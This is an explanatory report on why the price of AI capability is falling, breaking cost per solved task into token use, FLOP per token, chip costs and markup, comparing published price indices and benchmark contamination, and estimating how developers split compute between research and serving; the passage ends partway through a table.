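# Capability per dollar: separating hardware, algorithmic and allocation effects in the falling price of AI

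## What a capability-per-dollar figure is made of

Capability per dollar is the performance that a buyer of artificial intelligence gets for a given sum of money. Analysts usually report the inverse, the price of a fixed level of performance, such as what it costs from one year to the next for an AI model to reach a given score on a set of exam questions. Luke Emberson and David Roodman (2026), of the research institute Epoch AI, estimate in *The plunging price of thought* that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

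A fall like that can have several causes at once. Chips get cheaper, researchers find methods that need less arithmetic for the same answer, and sellers under pressure accept thinner margins. A developer can also spend more on building a model to make it cheap to run, so part of the saving is a cost moved from running the model to building it. Forecasts of future prices depend on the mix of these causes. For example, margins can shrink only to zero, while research may keep finding savings for years.

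In August 2026, Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, asked whether customers will keep paying a premium for the most advanced models as prices for older ones fall toward marginal cost. Estrada (2026), in *The Fed is watching AI token prices. Here’s why CFOs should, too*, gave two readings of a falling price. Models may be getting better and cheaper, so that businesses produce more per dollar, or they may be becoming interchangeable, so that providers have to undercut each other, and the same price series fits both readings.

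Some published figures also reflect buyers' choices. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses pay per million tokens (units of text) fell about 41% from its March peak, from $1.15 to 68 cents. The share of usage going to the most advanced models also fell, from about 53% to 45% between early August and September. When a firm moves routine work to a cheaper model, the average price falls even if no seller changes its prices.

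### The basic terms

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters through training, in which they run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the parameters after each step to improve the output. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the amount of arithmetic is called compute. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

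Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and providers quote prices per million tokens. Many recent models "reason", meaning they write a long stretch of intermediate text before answering, and the customer pays for that text too. In the runs that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examined, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost.

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, appears very often in this literature. A model's benchmark score is the share of tasks it gets right. "A given level of capability" nearly always means a given score on some benchmark, which is narrower than the phrase suggests.

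Open-weight models have public parameters, so any company with suitable chips can run one and sell access to it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) expect this competition to stop prices from staying much above the cost of the chips. They treat open-weight prices as a better guide to technical change than the prices of models that only one company sells.

### The cost of one solved task

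A model with cheap tokens can still be an expensive way to get an answer if it usually fails. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 10 cents and works one time in four, a correct solution costs 40 cents on average. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

The division assumes that attempts are independent and that someone can recognise the right answer and stop paying for further attempts. Its meaning changes slightly when it is applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single problem, as in *Token Arena* (2026). A model with 50% accuracy may solve half the problems every time and the other half never, so retrying doesn't help. In that case, the ratio is the spending per correct answer.

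The cost of an attempt is the number of tokens times the price per token, and the price per token breaks down further into arithmetic, the cost of arithmetic and the seller's margin. Put together:

**Cost per solved task = (tokens per attempt ÷ success rate) × FLOP per token × dollars per delivered FLOP × markup**

This is an accounting identity, so it is true by definition. It is useful because anything that changes the price must change at least one of the terms.

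*Tokens per attempt* depends on how long the model reasons and how wordy it is. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them.

*FLOP per token* depends mainly on the size of the model. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so Erdil (2025) counts 2 FLOP per parameter per token in *Inference economics of language models*. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 billion FLOP per token. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, need proportionally less. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, which adds a lot of computation when the text is long.

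*Dollars per delivered FLOP* is the least obvious term, because it depends on a good deal more than the price of a chip:

**Dollars per delivered FLOP = (purchase price ÷ hours of service life + running cost per hour) ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)**

A hypothetical chip costs $52,500, including its share of the server and building, and runs for four years, or about 35,000 hours. That is $1.50 an hour, and electricity, cooling and upkeep add another 30 cents. Its peak speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but it is idle most of the time and does useful arithmetic at only 10% of that speed. It therefore delivers 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour for $1.80, or $5 per 10¹⁸ FLOP.

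Each input affects the cost by a different amount. Doubling utilisation halves the cost. A fifth year of service cuts it by about a sixth. Halving the purchase price cuts it by 42%, because the electricity bill stays the same. Epoch AI defines chip performance per dollar as the computing performance of the chips sold in a quarter divided by the money spent on them, so its measure includes purchase price and peak speed but not the other inputs.

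Utilisation can easily be as low as 10% when a model writes text. To produce each token, the chip has to fetch all the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. One fetch can serve a batch of requests from many users. In Erdil's simplest case (one chip, short prompts), the chip time per token is either the time to do the arithmetic or the time to read the parameters divided by the number of requests in the batch, whichever is larger. If the invented chip reads 3 × 10¹² bytes per second and stores each parameter in two bytes, the two times are equal at a batch of about 330 requests. With 33 requests, the arithmetic units are busy a tenth of the time. A provider can therefore cut its cost per FLOP on the same chips by attracting more customers or writing better scheduling software.

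*Markup* is the price divided by the provider's cost. Erdil, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, found that the provider Fireworks seemed to charge less than twice the GPU rental cost for two open-weight models. The size of the markup depends partly on what counts as cost, since a rental price already includes the profits of the chip's owner and manufacturer. For models that only one company sells, outsiders mostly cannot see the markup. According to Forkast, OpenAI cut the price of its existing model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in late July 2026. A fivefold drop overnight is too sudden for a new generation of chips to explain. OpenAI could have cut its margin, or its serving software could have improved for months before the price changed, but outsiders can't tell which from the price list alone.

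The identity has no term for training. A developer pays for training once, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that more users spread that cost more thinly, whereas each use incurs its own inference cost. Training enters the price of a task only if someone divides the training bill by the number of tasks the model will ever serve and adds the result. Most published price series do not do this. The developer may recover the bill through the markup, or investors may cover it.

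### Two ways to get from $1.00 to $0.10

The numbers in this example are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. A model with a trillion parameters solves a certain task half the time, using 25,000 tokens per attempt. It runs on the chip described above, and the provider charges twice its cost. Each solved task costs the customer $1.00. A year later, the price has fallen to $0.10 in each of two scenarios.

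In case A, chips are 1.5 times better, researchers have found a way to get the same results with a quarter of the FLOP per token, and competition has cut the markup from 2 to 1.2. The three factors multiply to ten (1.5 × 4 × 1.67).

In case B, chips are again 1.5 times better and the markup is unchanged. The developer has trained a far smaller model on far more data than its size would normally justify, so FLOP per token fall 20-fold. The small model has to reason for longer, so it uses three times as many tokens per task. The factors again multiply to ten (1.5 × 20 ÷ 3).

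| | Before | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 25,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| Dollars per 10¹⁸ delivered FLOP | $5.00 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Markup | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| **Price per solved task** | **$1.00** | **$0.10** | **$0.10** |
| Price per million tokens | $20.00 | $2.00 | $0.67 |
| Provider's inference cost per solved task | $0.50 | $0.083 | $0.05 |
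| Inference FLOP per solved task | 10 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |

Token prices alone would show a tenfold fall in case A and a thirtyfold fall in case B, though the customer pays the same for finished work in both cases. Real indices have this problem too. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index per token and concludes that nobody can tell whether completed work got cheaper unless the index is paired with monthly token counts.

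Case B looks more efficient than case A when only inference compute is counted, but the comparison can change once training is included. If the developer spent an extra $50 million on training to make the small model good enough, that money bought 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at $3.33 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Spread over a billion tasks, the extra training comes to 5 cents and 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per task. This doubles the compute behind each answer to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is more than in case A. If the model solves ten billion tasks, the extra training falls to half a cent per task and case B uses less compute than case A. If it solves only a hundred million, each answer carries 50 cents of extra training and takes more compute in total than the old model needed to run. The tenfold headline figure is the same in all of these situations. The developer in case B used more training compute to make inference cheaper,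 and whether that saved anything depends on the number of tasks served, which no price series includes.

### Fixed-capability price and frontier cost

Both cases followed a single task at a single level of performance. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a set score is available on a given date. In Epoch AI's table of inference prices, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat that score at $0.12, so a buyer who needed only GPT-4's score could save money by switching.

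Erol and colleagues note that a new release can lower this price but not raise it, because it adds to the list of models a buyer can choose from. Gundlach and colleagues did find some price increases, generally where cheap platforms had stopped supporting older models, and they left those out of their analysis.

Frontier cost is the cost of running whichever model scores best at a given date, so both the model and the score change over time. On three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the fixed-capability price fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year while frontier cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The frontier estimate rests on the few models that set a new record on each benchmark in that period, so the range is more reliable than any single value within it.

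The two trends are compatible, as an example from Gundlach and colleagues shows. Suppose the price of inference falls tenfold, but beating the old record by one percentage point takes a hundred times more inference. Matching the old record then costs a tenth of its original cost, while setting the new one costs ten times that original cost. In the identity, cheaper chips and leaner models lower the cost of both, but the record-setting model increases the tokens per attempt, or the FLOP per token, by a larger factor than the price falls.

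Today's record becomes a fixed capability that later models can reach for less money, so the rise is less steep for anyone willing to wait. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting reached that score with about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have roughly tripled. This is the reverse of case B, where tokens became much cheaper and the task needed more of them.

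Terminology varies across papers. Erol and colleagues use "frontier cost-of-pass" to mean the lowest cost of a correct answer among all available options, including human experts. Despite the name, it is a kind of fixed-capability price and does not measure the cost of running the highest-scoring model.

### What a forecaster does with each factor

A forecaster who has only the tenfold figure can extrapolate it to predict $0.01 for the following year. Separating the factors gives different forecasts for the two cases.

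In case A the markup is down to 1.2, so competition can lower the price by at most another factor of 1.2 before the provider sells at a loss. If chips and research improve by as much again and the markup disappears, the task costs about 1.4 cents. In case B the next price depends on whether the developer can afford another large increase in training. If it can't, and only chips improve, the price falls to 6.7 cents. Competition could halve that price by reducing the markup, but the markup also pays for the training.

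Each factor has its own kind of limit. Chip improvement is comparatively well documented. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. This growth depends on engineering and manufacturing, so a tenfold gain in one year would be surprising. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so a model that already solves half its tasks can at most double its success rate.

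Research progress has no such obvious ceiling, but it is harder to project because it depends on new ideas. Epoch AI suspects that models below some number of parameters are too small to handle long, varied tasks well, however they are trained. If so, FLOP per token cannot keep falling at the recent pace for every kind of work, even if benchmark scores make that seem possible.

Training budgets can grow only as long as companies can fund them. Josh You of Epoch AI (2026) estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, annual spending would rise from about $40 billion to $640 billion in two years. A price decline that depends on such growth in training budgets will slow when investment or revenue growth slows, even if chips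 and research keep advancing as before.

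## Choosing what to hold constant when measuring the price of capability

Dividing a fall in price among its causes requires knowing how large the fall was, and the published estimates differ enormously. One index in *The Price of Intelligence*, by Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, falls 7% a year. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) found prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

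Both can be right, because studies put a price on different things (a token, a full benchmark run or a solved task). They also differ in what they hold fixed, which months they cover, and how hard the chosen score was to reach at the time. The table lists the main estimates from slowest to fastest. A 13-fold fall means the price ends the year at one thirteenth of its starting level.

| Study | Fall per year | Period | Unit priced | Method |
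|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Intelligence*, matched-model index | 1.07-fold (7%) | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token | Follows the list price of each existing product |
| *The Price of Intelligence*, hedonic index | 1.7-fold (40%) | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token | Regression of all list prices on estimated capability |
| Erol and colleagues | 3.2-fold (AIME 2024) to 24.5-fold (MATH-500) | Roughly the year to early 2025 | Correct answer | Cheapest model or human expert for each problem |
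| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | April 2024 to November 2025 | Benchmark run | Price of reaching a set score |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13-fold | 2023 to 2026 | Benchmark question | Cheapest mix of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reaches a set score |
| Cottier and colleagues | 9- to 900-fold | November 2021 to February 2025 | Token | Cheapest model that reaches a set score |

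### Pricing tokens or pricing answers

Token prices are a poor guide to what an answer costs, though they are convenient because they are public and go back years. Zou (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on twelve kinds of task, from competition mathematics to work in which the model acts over many steps. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Google's Gemini 3 Flash has a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more across all the tasks, which implies that it used roughly seven times as many tokens. Even a single model can use 9.7 times as many thinking tokens on one run of a query as on another, so cost per task should be averaged over many questions or many repeated runs.

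Erol and colleagues price correct answers instead of tokens. Their measure, cost-of-pass, is the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it is correct. For each problem, they take the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and a human expert, then average the results over the benchmark. They repeated the calculation with the models on sale at successive dates and found that the average fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME, a harder American mathematics exam.

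Using the human expert's fee as the starting price may explain part of that gap. Suppose an expert charges $10 for a problem that no model can solve, and the first model to solve it does so for $4. The measure then falls only 2.5-fold. A series that follows a fixed benchmark score has no price until a model reaches that score, so it would begin at $4, before the steep early decline.

Gundlach and colleagues measure the cost of a full benchmark run, including the tokens a model generates for questions it gets wrong. They don't divide that cost by the success rate, but this makes little difference to a trend at a fixed score. If every model in the series gets about 50% of the questions right, dividing each cost by 0.5 doubles all the prices and leaves their rate of decline unchanged.

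### Which score, and counted from when

For each of many scores across six benchmarks, Cottier and colleagues listed the models that matched or beat the score and fitted a trend to the successive record-low prices per token. Three of their series for GPQA Diamond end with the same model, Microsoft's Phi 4, which came out in December 2024 at $0.12 per million tokens.

| Score to match | First model to reach it | Total fall by December 2024 | Fitted annual rate |
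|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4, March 2023, $37.50 | 313-fold in 21 months | about 40-fold |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, $15.00 | 125-fold in 13 months | about 47-fold |
| 53% | GPT-4o, May 2024, $7.50 | 63-fold in 7 months | about 900-fold |

The smallest total fall produces the largest annual rate. GPT-4o had been out for only seven months when Phi 4 matched it, and the annual figure assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. Nobody observed the resulting 900-fold fall, which would have brought the price of GPT-4o's score down to about a cent per million tokens by May 2025.

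In the same data, prices fell most slowly, by about 9-fold a year, for performance at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a general knowledge exam (MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (HumanEval). Each series covers about a year and a half. Cottier and colleagues warned that the fastest declines had all happened in the most recent year and might not last.

The method also counts models that score far higher than required. Phi 4, for example, scored 53% on GPQA Diamond but still sets the price for a score of 33%. This is correct for a buyer, who doesn't mind getting a better model than they need. As a result, the price of a low score can drop suddenly when a seller releases a good cheap model, then stay flat for a long time because no seller has a reason to offer a worse model for less.

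Emberson and Roodman tracked the lowest cost of reaching a range of scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. They treated each reasoning setting and token budget as a separate option, because the cheapest way to match an old model that used many reasoning tokens may be a strong new model that uses few. A table of token prices cannot show this, since all the settings of a model share one token price. On average, the cost of a given score fell 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year.

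The average combines quite different rates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the study by Roodman and Bye (2026), reports that costs fall 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The rate depends even more on how long ago a model first reached a given level of performance. It is 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* adds that the slowdown is pronounced in three of the five benchmarks.

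This ageing probably explains part of the range that Cottier and colleagues found. Their 900-fold rate comes from the first seven months of a new level, and their 9-fold rates come from longer series for easier levels. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors remove it. If so, the fast early decline comes from a shrinking markup as well as better technology.

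An example from Roodman and Bye shows how much a single case can depend on details. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold fall. Roodman and Bye date o3 to January 31, 2025, which makes the interval just under 18 months and the rate a little over 80-fold a year. But that was the release date of the smaller o3-mini, and the full o3 came out in April. If the 30 cents refers to the full model, the interval is about two and a half months shorter and the annual rate is above 160-fold. If the $0.0004 already reflects OpenAI's 80% price cut for Luna in late July 2026, that cut alone accounts for a factor of five in the fall.

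Roodman and Bye extend the 13-fold rate back to November 2021 on what they call coarser evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI tracked costs only from 2023 and extrapolated earlier costs, so the estimate is more reliable for the past three years than for the past five.

### Following products or following quality

All the fixed-score studies use only the cheapest qualifying offer. A statistical agency adjusting national output for falling prices needs an average over everything on sale. Agencies often use a matched-model index, which compares each product's price with its price a month earlier. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in the consumer price index.

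The method works badly when improvement comes through new products. Suppose a model sells for $10 per million tokens, and a month later a much better one appears at the same price. If neither price changes, the index doesn't move, because it compares each model's price only with that same model's earlier price. Yet buyers now get far more for their money. Economists have found the same problem with microprocessors, where makers left the prices of existing chips alone and put the improvement into new ones.

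A hedonic index uses regression to estimate what the new product would have cost at the old prices, given its quality. For AI this requires a number for quality. Zhu estimates one from 4,605 scores that 782 models achieved on 64 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing:

**Log-odds of score = sharpness × (capability − difficulty) + error**

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. It is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a sharpness, which is how strongly its scores separate good models from weak ones. Zhu sets the difficulty of GPQA Diamond to 0 and its sharpness to 1. A model with a capability of 1 should score about 73% on it, and about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty is 1.

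Few benchmarks are useful for both old and new models, because the old ones become too easy. Ten benchmarks, which Zhu calls anchors, have enough scores from before and after July 2024 to link the two groups. The method first fits the anchors alone and then places all the other benchmarks relative to them, so any fault in the anchors affects the whole scale.

With a capability for each model, the regression is short:

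**Log price = constant + premium × capability + month effect + error**

The premium is how much more a buyer pays for a more capable model in the same period. The month effects show how the price of constant capability changes over time, and they form the index. Zhu re-estimates the equation over successive windows of 13 months, so that the premium can change. The change in the index from one month to the next then splits exactly into two parts:

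**Change in index = change in average log price − premium × change in average capability**

In the example with two $10 models, suppose that the new one is one unit more capable and that one unit normally doubles the price (a premium of 0.69 in logs). The average price is unchanged but average capability has risen by half a unit, so the index falls by 0.35 in logs, or about 29%. The matched-model index shows no change.

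In the real data, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about one and a half standard deviations over the whole period, which is worth 0.58 a year in log price according to Zhu's regression. Subtracting this from the price rise gives a capability-adjusted fall of 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%. The matched-model index fell by only 0.07 a year, about a seventh of that decline.

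The 95% interval for the hedonic rate is wide, from 0.11 to 0.89 (a decline of 10% to 59% a year). The point estimate also depends on the premium, because the entire decline comes from the quality term. The premium is hard to estimate because capability is itself an estimate. Random error in it weakens the measured relation between capability and price, which makes the premium look smaller than it is.

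Zhu tried three ways of handling error in the capability estimates. The method Zhu chose in advance draws twenty plausible capability values for each model from its benchmark scores, and it gives the rate of 0.51. Because the draws carry no information about price, they shrink the premium to about 61% of its uncorrected size. Treating the capability estimates as exact gives 0.89. A standard correction, which pulls imprecise estimates toward the average of models that entered in the same month, gives 0.75. We can't tell from the data which method is right, so 0.51 is best read as the low end of the three results.

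All three rates use posted prices and weight every listing equally. Large customers often negotiate unpublished discounts. If those discounts grew over the period, the prices buyers actually paid fell faster than the index.

### A few releases made most of the decline

The hedonic index fell unevenly, and two of its eighteen monthly movements, in February and September 2025, account for half of the total change. In September the index fell by 0.23 in logs, and Zhu attributes 43% of that fall to GPT-5 nano and 21% to GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made up much of February's fall, and the small versions of GPT-4.1 made up nearly all of a smaller fall in May. In each of these months, listings already on sale moved the index by at most 0.002.

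The matched-model index missed so much of the decline because it compares only products on sale in both months, and their prices barely changed during that time.

The index fell by 0.81 from February to December 2025, then rose by 0.05 over the seven months from January to July 2026. The interval for those seven months runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28, so a slow decline may have continued. An annual rate of 0.51 averages the steep decline and the flat months after it, so it matches neither period. Starting one month later leaves out the February drop and lowers the rate to 0.43. Zhu concludes that a rate fitted to such a short and uneven period can't support a forecast.

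The first version of the paper shows how a change in data source can distort a price index. It reported a decline of 0.73 a year, and the version dated November 2026 replaces it. The earlier figure included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The live pages listed different products: 286 of July's 295 listings disappeared in August, and 233 new ones appeared. The 203 models with a price in both months showed a median change of zero. The index fell because the source had changed, so Zhu now ends the series in July.

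### Contaminated benchmarks

Benchmark contamination happens when a model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them. The model then scores higher than its general ability would justify. If newer models have seen more of the old tests, their measured capability grows faster than their actual capability, and the price of capability appears to fall faster than it does.

The cleanest way to look for contamination is to compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication. Zhu could not do this for seven of the ten anchors because those benchmarks are older than almost every model in the data. A second test checked whether models of equal overall capability but from different years perform differently on each benchmark. They did on six of the nine anchors that could be tested. This is consistent with contamination, but models from different years also differ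 in other ways. Developers' own reports supply 40% of the scores on the anchors, against 19% on the other benchmarks, which makes it harder to determine whether contamination is the cause.

Zhu then removed the six suspect anchors and rebuilt the scale. This changed the price index much more than the ranking of models, which stayed almost identical (rank correlation 0.998, where 1 means exactly the same order).

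| Treatment of error in capability | Annual fall, all ten anchors | Annual fall, six removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (chosen in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Standard correction | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

*All figures are in logs. A fall of 0.34 is about 29% a year, and a fall of 0.89 is about 59%.*

A price index can change even when the ranking of models doesn't, because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Suppose two models on sale in the same month cost $1 and $4, and the scale puts the $4 model one unit higher. Each unit of capability then multiplies the price by four. If average capability rises by one unit over the next year and average prices stay the same, the index falls to a quarter of its starting value. Now suppose a revised scale keeps the two models in the same order but puts them two units apart,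 and still shows a gain of one unit over the year. Each unit then multiplies the price by only two, so the index falls by half.

The data showed a similar pattern. Removing the anchors barely changed the gain in average capability but roughly halved the premium under two of the three treatments. Under the treatment chosen in advance, the slowdown was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

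The exercise shows that the size of the decline depends heavily on six anchor benchmarks of doubtful quality. The decline is clear under every treatment when all ten anchors are included, but without those six, only one of the three intervals excludes zero, and only just. This does not show that the lower rates are correct, because the list of suspect anchors came from Zhu's own test, and an anchor that passed the test may still be contaminated.

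Fixed-score studies are also vulnerable to inflated results, because they use the cheapest model that reaches a score, and a single cheap model with an inflated score can lower the price for the whole series. A hedonic index would at least average that model with hundreds of others. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that developers may tune models to well-known benchmarks, which they call "benchmark-maxxing". Hindustan Times reports that they hold this cannot explain the whole decline.

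### Has completed work become cheaper?

Emberson and Roodman find a 13-fold fall in price a year, while the hedonic index shows a 1.7-fold fall. Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest offers and the index averages all of them, but this difference explains little of the gap. Zhu checked this by tracking the lowest token price among models above a set capability. It fell 37% a year for models above the January 2025 median and 57% a year for models in what was then the top quarter, whereas a 13-fold fall is 92% a year.

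Weighting models by use brings the estimates closer together. For 56 models with usage records from the marketplace OpenRouter, a quality-adjusted (hedonic) price index for 2025 fell about 7-fold a year. When each model was weighted by the tokens it served, the index fell more than 20-fold a year. This suggests that heavily used models became cheaper for their quality much faster than the average listed model. But the data cover only one year and one marketplace, and the weighted estimate could range from about 5-fold to nearly 60-fold.

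Emberson and Roodman's data also start earlier, in 2023, and include the steep declines that followed GPT-4, while the hedonic index starts in January 2025. Emberson and Roodman also measure the cost of answering a question, which falls faster than the token price if newer models need fewer tokens for the same result.

Zhu tried to measure that last effect by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it needs to complete a fixed set of tests. The results don't show whether the index is rising or falling. One version rises 0.31 a year in logs, another rises 0.79, and a third falls 0.48. The three versions cover different months, and all their intervals include zero.

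The main cause is limited data on token use. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis measured the token counts once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. About two thirds of the monthly observations therefore use a count taken later, and the index cannot capture changes in a model's token use while it was on sale.

The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost-performance frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both price and score. So this work neither supports nor contradicts their 13-fold figure. Zhu has withdrawn the result for completed tasks reported in the first version of the paper.

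### Matching the measure to the question

For a company that has built a product on one model and does not plan to change it, the right guide to costs is a matched-model index, which tracks the prices of the same models over time. Based on that index, the company can expect its price to fall only a few percent a year, with an occasional large cut such as the one for GPT-5.6 Luna. Better models from other sellers do not reduce its bill until it switches.

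A buyer with a fixed job who is willing to switch models needs the fixed-capability price per solved task. The best estimate would come from running tasks like the buyer's own on each new model and counting all the tokens. Failing that, Emberson and Roodman's figures are the closest published match, adjusted for how long ago a model could first do the job. If a job costs $1 today and the first model able to do it appeared two years ago, their late rate of 4.7-fold a year implies a cost of about 21 cents next year. Their average rate of 13-fold would give 8 cents, which is probably too optimistic.

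Anyone who always buys the best model available should use frontier cost instead, which has been rising.

A hedonic index is better for national statistics because it covers the whole market and captures improvements from new products. A statistical agency would have to publish a range instead of a single number. On current evidence, that range is a price decline of 29% to 59% a year for text and code. The index would also need usage weights to reflect what buyers pay for.

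To divide the decline among its causes, a researcher should use the price of reaching one fixed score over at least a year or two, counted per task so that changes in token use are included. The data on chips and markups have to cover the same months. It makes little sense to divide a rate extrapolated from seven months in 2024 by a hardware trend measured over several years, because the short period may reflect one unusually cheap release. It also helps to repeat the calculation at several scores. The GPQA Diamond series for three different scores end with the same model, but their annual rates differ by a factor of more than twenty.

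## Where AI developers spend their compute

AI developers use most of their compute for things other than the tasks customers pay for. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an analysis of the company's IPO prospectus. The identity for cost per solved task does not include most of the remaining spending.

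### What the compute is for

| Use | What happens | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and failed runs | Researchers test ideas at small scale, rehearse the big run and train models that never come out | Almost nothing |
| Final pretraining | The model that customers will use learns to predict text from a huge collection of it | Reasonable estimates for open-weight models, rough ones for others |
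| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, and training makes its successful approaches more likely | Little, since developers seldom publish the amount |
| Synthetic data | Existing models write examples for new ones to learn from | Almost nothing |
| Internal use | Staff use models for programming and research | Occasional figures |
| Serving customers | The finished model answers paying and free users | Totals, if the company publishes accounts |

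The split between research and serving differs from the split between training and inference, because reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation and internal use are research costs even though they consist largely of running models. Internal use is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, coding-agent usage by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month. Epoch valued that usage at the prices outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own cost is lower by whatever markup those prices include.

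Analysts estimate the cost of a single training run by multiplying either the number of chips by the hours and the hourly rent, or the run's FLOP by the cost of a delivered FLOP. Rent serves as a proxy for the purchase price and running costs. For GPT-4o, Epoch AI uses a range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $19 million to $94 million on H100 chips at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour.

A company's total computing capacity is easier to estimate than how it uses that capacity. Epoch AI converted the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, but this estimate doesn't show how OpenAI uses them. A company also may not use all the chips it owns. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

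Outsiders need a developer's accounts to see how it divides its compute among uses, and leaked accounts can mislead. Epoch AI based a breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending on projections in the press, which put revenue at $4.5 billion and the loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation at $5.2 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* later reported actual revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. The two losses are defined differently, so the projection may have been less wrong than it looks, but anyone inferring costs from it would have had to guess at the difference.

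### Experiments and final runs

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending starts from press reports of documents that investors received in September 2024. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute "amortized over multiple years", meaning that it spread the research cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them, and got $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

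Epoch compared OpenAI's spending on R&D compute with the cost of the final training runs for models it released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch estimated its cost by assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle (63,000 chips, 122 days, $2.10) give about $390 million. The final runs together cost about $500 million, or roughly a tenth of the spending on R&D compute.

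The estimate has wide error bars, but final training runs remain a minority of R&D spending even when the inputs change. With all three inputs at their highest, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, still under a quarter of the R&D total. If research spending was $1 billion, the total falls to $4 billion and the share of final runs rises only to about 12%. The accounts are also uncertain, since the figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections. They presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

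Epoch calculated the other nine tenths by subtraction. This remainder includes experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI trained but never released, in unknown proportions.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the comparison for both companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

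| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
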